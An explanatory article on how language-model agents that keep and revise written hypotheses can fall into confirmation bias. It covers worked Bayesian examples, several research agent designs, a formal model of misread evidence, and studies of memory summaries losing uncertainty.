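# Confirmation bias in language-model agents that store and refine their own hypotheses

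## What does it mean for an agent to use its own hypotheses as memory?

A language-model agent is a computer program built around a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude. The model reads and writes text, and some of what it writes is commands to other software, such as to open a file, run a program or search for certain words. The output of each command goes back to the model as text, and the model picks the next command. People use agents to repair faulty code, research questions and run simulated experiments. In much of this work, the agent has to find out why something is happening before it can do anything about it. Many agents write down their current explanation, reread it at later steps, act on it and revise it as results come in. These stored explanations are the agent's hypothesis memory.

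An agent that stores a written explanation doesn't have to work everything out again at each step. The explanation also affects what the agent does next, and so which evidence it collects. Psychologists have found that people tend to favour evidence for hypotheses they already hold, which is called confirmation bias. Researchers now ask whether agents do the same with their own hypotheses, and whether a wrong first guess can stay in an agent's notes long after the results should have led the agent to remove it.

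### The loop and the context

Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". *DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of one turn of this loop, from a simulated world where agents tackle scientific problems. The model receives a description of its surroundings and its recent history. It writes a short thought (it has to get through the door in front of it) and an action (open the door). The simulator returns a message that the door is open. The program running the model then adds the thought, action and message to the history and calls the model again.

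That surrounding program is the scaffold. It builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and manages its memory. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so on each call it has only what it learned in training and the text the scaffold provides.

The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" that holds the instructions, the messages so far, the output of every tool and the model's own writing. Its size is limited. One of Jansen and colleagues' agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, filled its 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) in about 40 steps, while the harder tasks allowed 1,000. To make room, the scaffold deleted the oldest steps and left a marker in their place. Anthropic's newest models can take in a million tokens.

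Even so, the problem has only eased. Models still find it harder to recall what is in their context as it grows. Anthropic describes this decline as gradual and attributes it partly to how models relate every token to every other, so that a thousand tokens make about a million pairs and a million tokens make a trillion. Training data also contains fewer long texts than short ones. Liu (2026), in *Track, Rank, Crack*, describes a related effect, in which later search results bury early findings, and blames it for a drop in accuracy on questions that require an agent to chain several facts together. A plain agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 54.6% of the two-link questions exactly right, but only 42.0% of the four-link ones. Longer chains also give an agent more chances to make a mistake, so the drop alone doesn't show that buried findings are the cause.

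Some jobs are too long to fit in any context. An agent may work on a large program over many separate sessions, and, in Anthropic's words as quoted by VentureBeat, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". So agents keep notes. In the simplest arrangement, the model writes to a file outside the context and reads it back later. Anthropic gives the example of Claude playing the video game Pokémon. Claude kept tallies of its training over thousands of steps, drew maps, and recorded which attacks worked against which opponents. When the scaffold cleared its context, Claude read the notes and continued playing.

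Scaffolds also shorten the history. In compaction, the model summarises a conversation that is approaching the context limit, and a new context starts from the summary. A lighter method deletes old tool output and leaves the rest. Anthropic considers this one of the safest ways to save space, since an agent seldom needs to see an old raw result again. But when an agent is testing an explanation, the raw results are its evidence, and after the deletion it has only what it wrote about them at the time.

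### Observations, hypotheses and plans

Take an invented case. An online shop has changed the price of a product, and some customers still see the old one. The shop's owner asks an agent to find the fault. Like most large sites, the shop has a cache, a store of ready-made pages that saves the computers from building each page anew. A cache goes stale when it keeps serving a page after the facts behind the page have changed. The agent suspects this, and over the next hour its note goes through three versions:

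- After step 5: "Some customers see the old price. The cache is probably stale. Next: clear the cache and reload the page."
- After step 9: "Cleared the cache and the right price appeared. The cache is stale. Next: make cached pages expire sooner."
- After step 20: "The old price is back. The cache is stale again. Next: find out what keeps refilling it."

Each version holds an observation, a hypothesis and a plan, in that order. The observation records what the agent saw. The hypothesis proposes a cause, which the agent has not seen and could be wrong about. The plan is neither true nor false, but it usually makes sense only if the hypothesis is true. For example, there would be no reason to shorten the life of cached pages if the cache weren't causing the problem. The agent drops the word "probably" in the second version. By the third, it states its guess as flatly as its observation, so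 a model that reads the note in a fresh context can't tell from the wording which of the two it can rely on.

In practice, observations and hypotheses are easily confused. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, discuss an agent whose calls to an outside service keep timing out. The timeouts are observations. A typical memory would store "API X failed", which is a hypothesis, since a temporary limit on the number of requests would cause the same timeouts. An agent can confuse the two even when its memory has separate slots for them. One of Jansen and colleagues' agents stored as a measurement that it had moved directly in front of a pink animal, then recorded three steps later that the animal was grass.

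### How far a result should move a hypothesis

Bayes' rule is probability theory's standard for revising a hypothesis, and the shop example shows how it works. Suppose ten servers share the work of sending out the shop's pages, and one of them may have missed the price update. Customers who happen to reach that server would see the old price even if the cache were fresh. For simplicity, assume that the stale cache and the server that missed the update are the only two candidates, and that the agent starts with a probability of 0.6 for the cache and 0.4 for the server. The odds on the cache are then 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

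Bayes' rule says to multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result was under each explanation:

new odds = old odds × P(result, if the cache is stale) / P(result, if a server missed the update)

The first result came when the agent cleared the cache and saw the right price. If the cache was stale, clearing it should work with probability, say, 0.9. If one server in ten was at fault, a single reload would still reach a good server with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1.5. The result didn't favor either explanation, so the agent should have kept the word "probably" in the second version of the note.

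Next, the old price came back. With a stale cache, this could happen if the clearing had missed a copy somewhere, with a probability of perhaps 0.4. With a bad server still in service, it was much more likely, perhaps 0.8. The result is twice as likely under the server explanation, so it halves the odds in favour of the cache, from 1.5 to 0.75. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 0.43, so the cache is now slightly less likely than the server. A careful third version of the note would have put the server first and kept the cache as a possibility, because one result of this strength falls far short of refuting it.

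A better test would be to switch the cache off and reload the page 30 times. A single old price would show that the cache was not the only cause. If one server in ten was serving the old price, 30 random reloads would all miss it only about 4% of the time, so 30 correct prices would raise the probability of the cache explanation from 0.43 to about 0.95. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, calls an observation diagnostic to the extent that its likelihood ratio differs from 1. He also reports that people commonly ask how well a result fits their own hypothesis without asking how well it fits the alternative. An agent that made this mistake would note that the right price was 90% likely if the cache was stale, and count it as support.

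Few agents do this arithmetic, though some designs have the model write down a probability beside its evidence, as in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). We can still use it to judge an agent's updates. If the assumed likelihoods are fair, an agent that still treats the cache as the likely cause after the old price returns has under-reacted by an amount we can calculate. In real debugging, nobody knows the likelihoods exactly, and there are usually more than two possible causes.

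### Where confirmation bias can enter

Nickerson defines confirmation bias as looking for or interpreting evidence in a way that favours what a person already believes or expects, or "a hypothesis in hand". The entry *Confirmation bias* in FORRT's glossary for researchers also includes how people recall evidence. Some work on language models uses the term more narrowly. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) use it to mean the tendency to seek supporting evidence, which they measure with a number-rule game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The broad sense is more useful for an agent that keeps notes, because the bias can enter when the agent chooses a test, reads the result, or records or recalls what happened.

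In the shop, the agent's choice of tests would be biased if it kept clearing the cache and never checked the servers. Even if it read and recorded every result accurately, it would never test the rival explanation.

An agent can interpret results in a biased way even when its tests are good. When the old price comes back, this is evidence against the cache hypothesis, but the agent writes "stale again". Nickerson describes the same habit in people, who tend to discredit unwelcome evidence or explain it away. But such explanations are sometimes right, and there may really be a second cache. A single reinterpretation is therefore weak evidence of bias. Showing bias requires a pattern, such as an agent holding results against its hypothesis to a much higher standard than results in its favour.

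As for recording, suppose the old price had also turned up on a page the shop never caches, and the agent left this out of its note because it didn't seem to fit. Nickerson cites experiments by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn in which people remembered evidence as agreeing with their theories better than it had. Unlike a person's memory, an agent's notes are a file, so an engineer can compare them with the full log and find the gap. But once the scaffold has deleted the raw output from the agent's context, the agent can't recover the missing fact by thinking harder, as a person might. It would have to run the test again, and the note gives it no reason to.

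Confirmation bias does not require a motive. Nickerson stresses that it is typically unwitting and appears even when people have no stake in the answer, which makes the idea easier to apply to software. It also helps to define an agent's "beliefs" as what the model states or acts on, with no claim about inner experience. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" for much the same purpose, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that the term leaves open whether the beliefs are genuine. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers evidence that highly capable models behave consistently enough for attributing beliefs to them to predict their behaviour well, which was not reliably true of early models. The same work warns against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence by the mechanisms people use. An agent's statements and actions can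 also conflict, as when it writes that a server is probably at fault but keeps clearing the cache.

Two other failings can produce the same sentence in the notes. One is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. If the shop's owner had written "I'm sure it's the cache", the agent might repeat this, and would perhaps have blamed the servers just as readily if the owner had suspected them. Removing the owner's opinion from the prompt should remove this effect, but confirmation bias would remain because the favoured hypothesis is already in the agent's notes.

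The other is lack of knowledge. An agent that doesn't know the shop runs on ten servers can't suspect that one of them is faulty, and "the cache is stale" may be the best explanation it has. An observer may find this hard to distinguish from bias, since an agent with only one explanation will fit every result to it. One way to find out is to tell the agent about the servers. If ignorance was the only problem, it should then check them.

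## How do agents store and revise hypotheses, and what do they gain from it?

The shop agent kept one note and rewrote it freely. Research systems usually give the notes more structure, such as a separate field for evidence, a score for each hypothesis, or a rule for when to drop one. This structure affects how an agent handles a result that doesn't fit its hypothesis. The four designs below date from 2024 to 2026. The two from 2024 ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which today's models far surpass, so their reported results are out of date. Their methods are less dated, and a 2026 system uses nearly the same update rule as one of them.

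### A list of findings that the agent updates at every step

Hypothesizer is one of three agents that Jansen and colleagues tested in DiscoveryWorld, their simulated world of scientific problems. Its working memory stores measurements and hypotheses. Each measurement is a sentence about something the agent observed, with the step number. Each hypothesis has a statement, a status (confirmed, rejected or pending) and a list of supporting evidence. The agent also keeps a running hypothesis about the whole task and a short plan.

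Each step takes two calls to the model. In the first, the model reads the current observation, its last three actions with its reasons for them, and the working memory. It then picks an action and explains how it will help evaluate the current hypothesis. In the second, the model looks at the result and updates the memory. After every 10 actions, another call condenses the memory to at most 40 entries.

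Jansen and colleagues print the memory from one successful run. The agent had to find out which of five animal species had migrated from an island, using a meter that measures two proteins. One species, the vortisquid, had levels of 0.38 and 0.46, while the others all had levels of 0.67 or more. The agent correctly concluded that the vortisquid was the odd one out, but it stored this conclusion as a measurement. The most important claim in the memory therefore had no status that later evidence could change. The records the agent labelled as hypotheses are mostly trivial, for example that pointing the meter at an animal will produce protein data.

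The memory has no separate field for contrary evidence. When the agent hypothesized that it could teleport to a red flag, its attempts to pick up the flag produced errors. It recorded these errors under "supporting evidence" and left the hypothesis pending. This did no harm, because the agent reached the flag soon afterwards. The printed memory also contains nothing from steps 39 to 148, so by the end the agent could no longer read anything it had learned in those 110 steps, including what hadn't worked.

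The closest comparison to Hypothesizer without its hypothesis store is a ReAct agent, which rereads its recent thoughts, actions and results but keeps no separate notes. Each agent made 40 attempts at each level of difficulty. Hypothesizer completed 11 of the easy tasks, 9 of the normal ones and 3 of the hardest, while ReAct completed 15, 7 and 7. Hypothesizer stated more of the facts behind the solution on easy tasks (34% against 25%) and normal ones (19% against 14%), but slightly fewer on the hardest (8% against 10%). Its advantage on the easy and normal tasks is uncertain, because the grader read Hypothesizer's tidy memory but had to search through all of ReAct's thoughts. On the tasks about plant nutrients, where an agent must infer a rule from plants that grew and plants that didn't, ReAct succeeded in 6 of 15 attempts and Hypothesizer in none. Hypothesizer cost about $10 per 100 steps,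 against $2 to $4 for ReAct.

### Scoring hypotheses by their predictions

*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that forms hypotheses about other players in a game. In one game, two players walk around a map and collect resources that stand for rock, paper or scissors, then meet for a duel. The agent never sees what its opponent has collected, so after each duel the model infers it from the agent's own collection and the score. The scaffold stores the history of duels and a list of hypotheses about the opponent's strategy, each with a value.

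Suppose the agent has just finished a duel. The model reads the whole history, along with the best of its earlier hypotheses, and writes a new one, perhaps that the opponent always plays rock. It then predicts the opponent's next play several times, once on the assumption that the new hypothesis is true and once for each of the five best older ones. After the next duel, the scaffold checks each prediction and updates the value of the hypothesis behind it:

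new value = old value + 0.3 × (reward − old value)

The reward is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The rule comes from research on Pavlovian conditioning. When a hypothesis reaches a value of 0.7, the agent treats it as validated, bases its play on it, and stops writing and scoring alternatives.

A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to gain the status, as its value rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. One wrong prediction always removes the status, because even a hypothesis at the maximum value of 1 drops to 0.4. The agent then goes back to looking for alternatives, with the full history of duels to draw on.

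This is a good defence against lock-in in games where a wrong hypothesis soon produces a wrong prediction. For example, an opponent might always play whatever would have beaten the agent's last move. If the agent keeps playing scissors, the opponent keeps playing rock, and "always plays rock" looks right. But once the agent acts on this and plays paper, the opponent switches to scissors and the hypothesis fails. A false hypothesis could stay validated for much longer where acting on it doesn't reveal the error. The scores also slightly overstate how good the hypotheses are, because the model rereads the history of duels whenever it makes a prediction. It could notice that the opponent keeps playing rock and predict correctly even from a poor hypothesis.

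Cross and colleagues compared their agent with PlanReAct, which has the same parts except for the module that writes and scores hypotheses. Against an opponent that always played rock, the full agent earned an average reward of 50.5 and PlanReAct earned 15.6. The gaps for paper and scissors were even larger. Against an opponent that responds to the agent's last move, the full agent earned 23.2 and PlanReAct 21.1, a difference well within the margin of error. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player chooses between cooperating and betraying the other, the full agent did better against six of the ten opponents and worse against four. Each average comes from only five episodes, but the gains against opponents that always played the same move are too large to explain by chance.

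Part of the gain came from keeping old hypotheses. The agent did much worse when it used only its latest hypothesis than when it also kept a few of the best earlier ones. Keeping more than three brought little further benefit.

### Checking hypotheses against past cases

An agent may have to work from a fixed set of evidence. In *Hypothesis-Driven Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Agarwal and Yamada (2026) gave models pictures that each showed one coloured shape, labelled "normal" or "anomaly". The models then had to count the anomalies in new pictures containing two to four shapes. The labels followed hidden rules. For instance, red shapes were anomalies and green ones were normal on a white background, while a black background reversed every label. Level 1 of the task used only white backgrounds, and Level 2 used both. Level 3 left out four of the 16 combinations of shape, colour and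 background, so models had to infer their labels from the rest.

A model first lists factors that might matter, such as colour or position. It then proposes hypotheses, and in a separate call it compares them with all the labelled pictures and marks each hypothesis valid or invalid. The scaffold deletes the invalid ones and passes the rest to the next round, where the model can refine them or add more. After three rounds, the remaining hypotheses go into the prompt with the labelled pictures, and a model answers the questions.

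The scaffold is therefore meant to delete any hypothesis that the evidence contradicts, and hypotheses have no score that could keep them in place after a failure. But the verifier is a language model and can misjudge a case. The scaffold also keeps no list of deleted hypotheses, so the model can propose the same wrong rule again.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote and checked the hypotheses in the main experiment, and three other models used them. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, first with the labelled pictures alone and then with the hypotheses added. The models reasoned step by step before answering.

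| Model that answered | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7 → 84.0 | 77.3 → 84.7 | 55.3 → 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 75.3 → 94.0 | 45.3 → 78.0 | 19.3 → 60.7 |
| Gemma3-12B | 52.0 → 82.7 | 34.0 → 80.0 | 40.7 → 59.3 |

The two smaller models gained the most, but they were using a more capable model's hypotheses, so their gains don't show how much an agent benefits from writing its own.

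Repeated checking improved the hypotheses. Agarwal and Yamada graded them by hand on a scale where 1 means the model found all the true rules and added no false ones. On Level 3, the full method scored 1, while a version that listed factors but wrote its hypotheses only once, with no checking, scored 0.36. Asking for hypotheses straight away scored 0. One rule produced this way was that a picture is normal if it shows a blue square on black "in the top-right position".

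### A confidence score for every hypothesis

*Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes HypoExplore, a system that designs neural networks for recognising images. Its hypothesis memory bank holds claims that a particular design choice will help. Each entry gives a reason for the claim and a result that would disprove it. It also includes a confidence score between 0 and 1, a log of the evidence for and against the claim, and notes on how earlier versions of the code failed.

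In each round, the system picks an earlier network to modify and up to four hypotheses to try out on it. Two of these have a good record so far, and two have a confidence close to 0.5, where a test should be most informative. A model writes the code for each new network, and the system trains it. Several feedback agents then interpret the result. One studies the accuracy figures, another looks at the images that the network got wrong, and a third compares the network with the one it came from. A last call to the model merges their opinions into a verdict on each hypothesis, supporting or contradicting it with a strength between 0 and 1. The scaffold then updates the confidence:

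- if the evidence supports the hypothesis: new confidence = c + 0.20 × strength × (1 − c)
- if the evidence contradicts it: new confidence = c − 0.20 × strength × c

Here c is the old confidence and 0.20 is the learning rate. New hypotheses start with a confidence of 0.5. The system labels a hypothesis confirmed above 0.75, refuted below 0.25, and uncertain in between.

Full-strength supporting results raise a new hypothesis's confidence to 0.60, 0.68, 0.744 and then 0.795, so the fourth result confirms it. Four full-strength contradictions refute a new hypothesis. If the model gives each supporting result a strength of 0.5, confirmation takes seven results. One full-strength contradiction lowers a newly confirmed hypothesis from 0.795 to 0.636, and it loses its confirmed status. A hypothesis with ten full-strength supporting results in a row would stay confirmed after one such contradiction,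 with a confidence of 0.757.

The published figures don't all follow this rule. One hypothesis is at 0.830 after three supporting results, but under the rule, three such results could raise it from 0.5 to at most 0.744. Some hypotheses in the printed examples start as high as 0.65, but even from there, three supporting results would not raise a hypothesis to 0.830.

HypoExplore and Hypothetical Minds use almost the same formula, which moves the score a fixed share of the way towards a target. They differ mainly in how they judge a result. In Hypothetical Minds, the model makes a prediction before the duel, and the scaffold checks whether it came true. In HypoExplore, the model decides after the experiment whether the result supports the hypothesis and how strongly, which leaves more room for a biased reading. Stating in advance what would disprove a hypothesis should help, if the model goes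 back to that statement.

Unlike Bayes' rule, the formula also has no term for how likely the result would be if the hypothesis were false. In the online shop, successfully clearing the cache had a likelihood ratio of 1, so repeating it should not change the odds. Under HypoExplore's rule, an agent that counted each successful clearing as full support would "confirm" the stale-cache hypothesis after four of them. The rule also depends on the order of the evidence. One supporting result followed by one contradiction gives 0.48, and the reverse order gives 0.52, whereas Bayes' rule gives the same answer either way.

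The labels then affect what the system tries next, because it is instructed to build on confirmed hypotheses, investigate uncertain ones and avoid refuted ones. A good idea that fails four times because of poor code may therefore rarely be tried again. By the end of the main run, the bank held 117 hypotheses, of which Koo and colleagues count 19 as confirmed and only 3 as refuted. That imbalance could come from lenient verdicts or from a sensible preference for testing promising ideas.

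There is some evidence that hypotheses with higher confidence scores are right more often. Koo and colleagues checked how often a hypothesis correctly predicted whether a new network would be better or worse than the one it came from. Hypotheses with a confidence between 0.25 and 0.5 were right 58% of the time, those between 0.5 and 0.75 were right 65% of the time, and those above 0.75 were right 80% of the time. Koo and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 50%. But applying a hypothesis, whatever its score, improved accuracy in about 62% of cases, so always predicting an improvement would be right about as often as the two lower groups. Only the top group clearly does better than that, and it has just 30 cases.

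The full system's best network reached 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, within 50 rounds. Without the hypothesis memory and hypothesis selection, the search improved faster at first but then stalled well below that level. Koo and colleagues show this comparison only as a plot with one curve for each version. The reduced version also used a simpler method to pick which network to modify, so the memory may not explain the whole difference.

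### Does it help to keep the raw evidence?

The designs differ in how much an agent can check when it comes to doubt a hypothesis.

| Design | What the model can reread | What it can't reread |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesizer | Its own one-sentence measurements | Older raw observations, and anything the summaries cut |
| Hypothetical Minds | The full history of duels | Low-scoring hypotheses |
| Hypothesis-Driven Reasoning | Every labelled picture | Deleted hypotheses and the reasons for deleting them |
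| HypoExplore | The verdicts on each hypothesis, with reasons, and the results of the network it is modifying | The full results of most other networks, which stay on file |

All of these designs keep more than the agent's conclusions, unlike ABBEL, which replaces the agent's history with a written summary of its beliefs. Hypothesizer comes closest to ABBEL, because it soon loses the raw results behind its measurements. HypoExplore's log keeps verdicts that go against a hypothesis, but each verdict is an interpretation of the results. If a feedback agent misreads a training curve, the model that plans the next experiment receives the misreading and the reason given for it, but usually not the curve.

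One of Agarwal and Yamada's side experiments suggests that keeping the raw evidence in the prompt may not be enough to stop a model from trusting bad hypotheses. Different models wrote the hypotheses, and GPT-4o always answered the questions. When GPT-4o used its own hypotheses on Level 3, its accuracy was 45.3%, ten points lower than with the labelled pictures alone. With hypotheses from the much smaller Gemma, its accuracy on Level 2 was 43.3%, down from 77.3%. On Level 2, every kind of shape in the questions also appeared among the labelled pictures, so GPT-4o could have looked up the answers. Agarwal and Yamada don't report how many of Gemma's hypotheses were false, but misplaced trust in bad ones is the most likely explanation for the 34-point drop. Their method checks the hypotheses against the pictures only while writing them, not when the model answers.

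## How can a wrong hypothesis persist as evidence accumulates?

A wrong hypothesis can persist because the agent uses it to decide what to test and also writes up the results, so the hypothesis can affect the evidence that should correct it. Liao and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing error. In their example, an agent that has stored "API X failed" avoids the service in later sessions. The service may have recovered within a minute, but the agent never makes the call that would reveal this.

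### From one note to the next

Suppose that one of the online shop's ten servers missed the price update, but the agent wrote in its notes that the cache is stale. The model reads the note and plans to clear the cache again and reload the page. This is a positive test, since the stale-cache hypothesis predicts that the right price will appear. But the right price would usually appear even if the real cause were one faulty server. Experiments with Wason's number-rule game measure how strongly language models prefer positive tests.

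When the old price comes back, the model has the note in its context and writes "stale again". The context then fills up, and the model summarises the past hour. It keeps what seems relevant to the cache and leaves out details that would have identified the faulty server, such as which server sent each page.

In the new context, the model reads that the cache is stale, that the agent has cleared it four times, and that cached pages now expire sooner. This work can look like support for the hypothesis, and the obvious next step is another test of the cache. Each step is defensible on its own, which makes the problem hard for the agent to detect.

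### Counting one clue three times

An agent can also become too confident by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose a customer sends in a saved copy of the page labeled as coming from the cache, and such a copy is twice as likely if the cache is stale as if a server missed the update. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds that the cache is stale rise from 1.5 to 3, and the probability from 0.6 to 0.75. The agent records both the new probability and the saved page.

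Later, the model reads the note, treats the saved page as evidence for the cache explanation, and raises the probability from 0.75 to 0.86. After the next summary it does so again and reaches 0.92. The odds are now 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12. The correct probability is still 0.75, because the agent has received no new evidence since the customer wrote in.

The extra confidence makes the hypothesis harder to overturn. Each time the old price comes back, the odds that the cache is the cause are halved. If those odds started at 3, it would take two such results to make the server the more likely cause, compared with four if they started at 12.

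Double counting can be less obvious than this. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) describes a teacher marking an unclear exam answer. The teacher can reasonably use what they know about the student to interpret the answer. But if they then treat the mark as new evidence of the student's ability, they count their earlier opinion twice. An agent makes the same mistake when it writes "stale again" because it already believed the cache was stale, and later counts that entry as a second piece of evidence.

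In *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019) model people who interpret each signal using their current belief, then update that belief as if the interpretation were the signal. They call this "double updating", and it can cause two people who see the same evidence to disagree more than before. An earlier version of the work, *Updating Beliefs with Ambiguous Evidence* (2013), points out that keeping only the interpretation saves computation but loses information. An agent also has only its interpretations left once its scaffold has deleted the raw results.

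### When misreading outweighs the evidence

Rabin and Schrag's model shows how much misreading it takes for a wrong belief to persist despite unlimited evidence. A person starts by assigning a probability of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses. Signals arrive one at a time, and each independently points to the true hypothesis with probability θ, which is between 0.5 and 1. When a signal goes against the hypothesis the person currently favours, they misread it as support with probability q. They read all other signals correctly, including any that arrive when the two hypotheses are tied. They then apply Bayes' rule to the signals they think they saw.

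Suppose the person favours the false hypothesis. The next signal can seem to support it for two reasons. It may really point the wrong way, which has probability 1 − θ. Or it may point the right way and the person misreads it, which has probability qθ. The wrong belief therefore tends to grow stronger when

(1 − θ) + qθ > 1/2

Subtracting 1 − θ from both sides and dividing by θ gives

q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

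If θ is 0.6, the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.17. If q is 0.3, a person who favours the false hypothesis reads a signal as supporting it with probability 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58, even though 60% of the signals point against it.

The person may still recover, since a run of contrary signals can bring the hypotheses back to a tie. If the favoured hypothesis is one signal ahead and each new signal seems to support it with probability p, where p is above 0.5, the chance of ever returning to a tie is (1 − p)/p. If the favoured hypothesis is false, this chance is 0.42/0.58, or 0.724, so the person has a 0.276 chance of never returning to a tie. If it is true, p is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72, and the chance of never returning is 0.611.

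From a tie, the next signal favours the false hypothesis with probability 0.4 and the true one with probability 0.6. If the person returns to a tie, the process starts again. The chance of ending up convinced of the false hypothesis is therefore

(0.4 × 0.276) / (0.4 × 0.276 + 0.6 × 0.611) ≈ 0.23

For a Bayesian who reads every signal correctly, the chance is zero.

An agent is more likely to end up wrong if it starts out favoring the false hypothesis. An agent that starts with a probability of 0.6 for the false hypothesis, as the shop's agent did for the cache, has in effect already seen one signal supporting it. Its chance of ending up wrong is 0.276 + 0.724 × 0.23, or about 44%. Clearer evidence greatly reduces the risk. When q is 0.5 and the person starts undecided, the chance of ending up wrong falls from 34% at θ = 0.6 to 13% at θ = 0.75 and 2% at θ = 0.9. If the signals are weak enough,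 even a slight bias makes it almost certain that the person will keep a wrong initial belief.

Rabin and Schrag expect a similar effect if people overlook contrary signals instead of misreading them. An agent would do this by leaving contrary results out of its notes. The wrong belief then tends to grow when 1 − θ is greater than (1 − q)θ, that is, when q exceeds 2 − 1/θ. This threshold is twice the earlier one because an omitted result, unlike a misread one, doesn't add support to the wrong belief. With θ at 0.6, the agent would have to omit more than a third of the contrary results.

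In one respect, the model suits an agent with notes better than it suits a person. The person in the model never reinterprets an old signal, even after changing their mind. Rabin and Schrag acknowledge that real people sometimes look back and realise that the signs were there all along, but an agent can't do this if its scaffold has deleted the raw results.

Other assumptions fit less well. Agents usually face more than two possible explanations, and some results are much stronger evidence than others. A clear error message may be hard to misread, and Rabin and Schrag expect less bias when feedback is objective. They also hold q constant, although they think it would probably rise with confidence. Most importantly, in the model a person's beliefs don't affect which signals arrive, while an agent chooses its tests. It could do worse than the model predicts by running only uninformative tests,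 or much better by finding a decisive one. The 23% is therefore an illustration, and the value of 0.3 for q is an assumption that doesn't come from any experiment on language models.

The model also suggests that an engineer reading a biased agent's notes should give contrary results more weight, relative to favourable ones, than the agent does. In the example, a recorded result in favour of the current hypothesis has a true likelihood ratio of only 0.72/0.58, or 1.24, because some of these entries are contrary results that the agent misread. The agent uses 1.5. That ratio is correct for a recorded contrary result, because the agent never misreads a favourable result as contrary.

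### Replacing the history with a written belief

In *ABBEL*, Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) tested how well models work from their own summaries. At each step, the model reads its previous belief, its last action and the result, and writes a new belief. It then chooses its next action in a separate call, where it sees only the task instructions and the new belief.

The tests used DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all far behind today's best models. The five tasks, with 40 attempts at each, were the word game Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind, Twenty Questions, guessing a city, and diagnosing a customer's technical problem. When models worked from their written beliefs instead of the full history, success fell by up to 50% for V3, 58% for R1 and 17% for Gemini, though in many other cases it fell little or not at all. Models that wrote beliefs but also kept the history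 generally avoided the large drops, so the main problem was losing the history.

In one game of Mastermind, R1 wrongly ruled out the secret code, 4518. It had guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were correct and in the right place. Given its previous belief, this left three possible codes: 4518, 4527 and 4537. But R1 relied on feedback from a guess of 4578, which it had never made, and concluded that the last digit must be 7. Its new belief listed only 4527 and 4537, and the next call would not include the history that could have exposed the mistake.

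R1 could discover this error by guessing 4527 next. The feedback would be that only two digits were in the right place, which fits neither code on its list. Lidayan and colleagues found that models did correct themselves when a result contradicted their beliefs, although sometimes too few turns were left to win. The errors they describe are reasoning mistakes, omissions and false memories, so the drop in success doesn't measure confirmation bias. It does show that an error can persist in a written belief without any preference for supporting evidence.

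Training corrected much of the problem. Lidayan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards for success. In some versions they also rewarded it for writing good beliefs, which they called belief grading. In Combination Lock, a game like Wordle with three characters, the grader checked whether the belief listed exactly the characters still possible in each position. In a programming task where the model questions a simulated user, the grader measured how well the model could reconstruct the user's latest answer from the new belief. The table compares the trained models.

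| Task | Full history | Belief only | Belief only, with belief grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination Lock: wrong guesses per game (lower is better) | 9.7 | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| Programming: tasks fully solved (higher is better) | 39.3% | 31.4% | 35.6% |

Belief grading closed the whole gap in the game and about half of it in programming. On a third task, searching for answers to up to 16 questions, belief-only models did about as well as full-history models even without grading. Summaries can therefore work well when a model has learned what to keep.

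### How "probably" disappears

Even a summary with the right facts can leave out how uncertain they were. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts. Kwon gave them a casual remark, phrased in five tentative ways, that a user called Alice had been promoted to administrator. Both products stored it as a plain fact every time, while a store that kept the messages word for word never did. Kwon then ran mem0 with four language models, and each one removed the tentative wording in at least four of the five cases.

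The wording of a stored note matters because agents act on it. Kwon gave five models a note about Alice, who had only basic access, and asked them to decide on her requests. When the note said "Alice's clearance is admin", every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When it said she was "probably" an administrator, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 granted none, and the other three models granted between 24% and 40%. But four of the five models treated "reportedly" like a plain statement. Agents should therefore mark guesses in their notes with "probably".

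Both products updated the stored fact when the same conversation later included a correction. Without one, the false certainty persisted, and an agent that has stopped testing its hypothesis also receives no correction. Kwon found that asking the memory model to preserve the speaker's uncertainty cut wrongly granted requests from 45% to 10%, while statements that were certain to begin with stayed certain. These were constructed scenarios about users' remarks, so they don't measure how often agents drop "probably" from their own hypotheses.

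Models also add certainty in ordinary rewriting. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and had another model judge whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain. Most of the models increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they reduced it. Exceptions included Llama 3.3, which more often made the medical sentences less certain.

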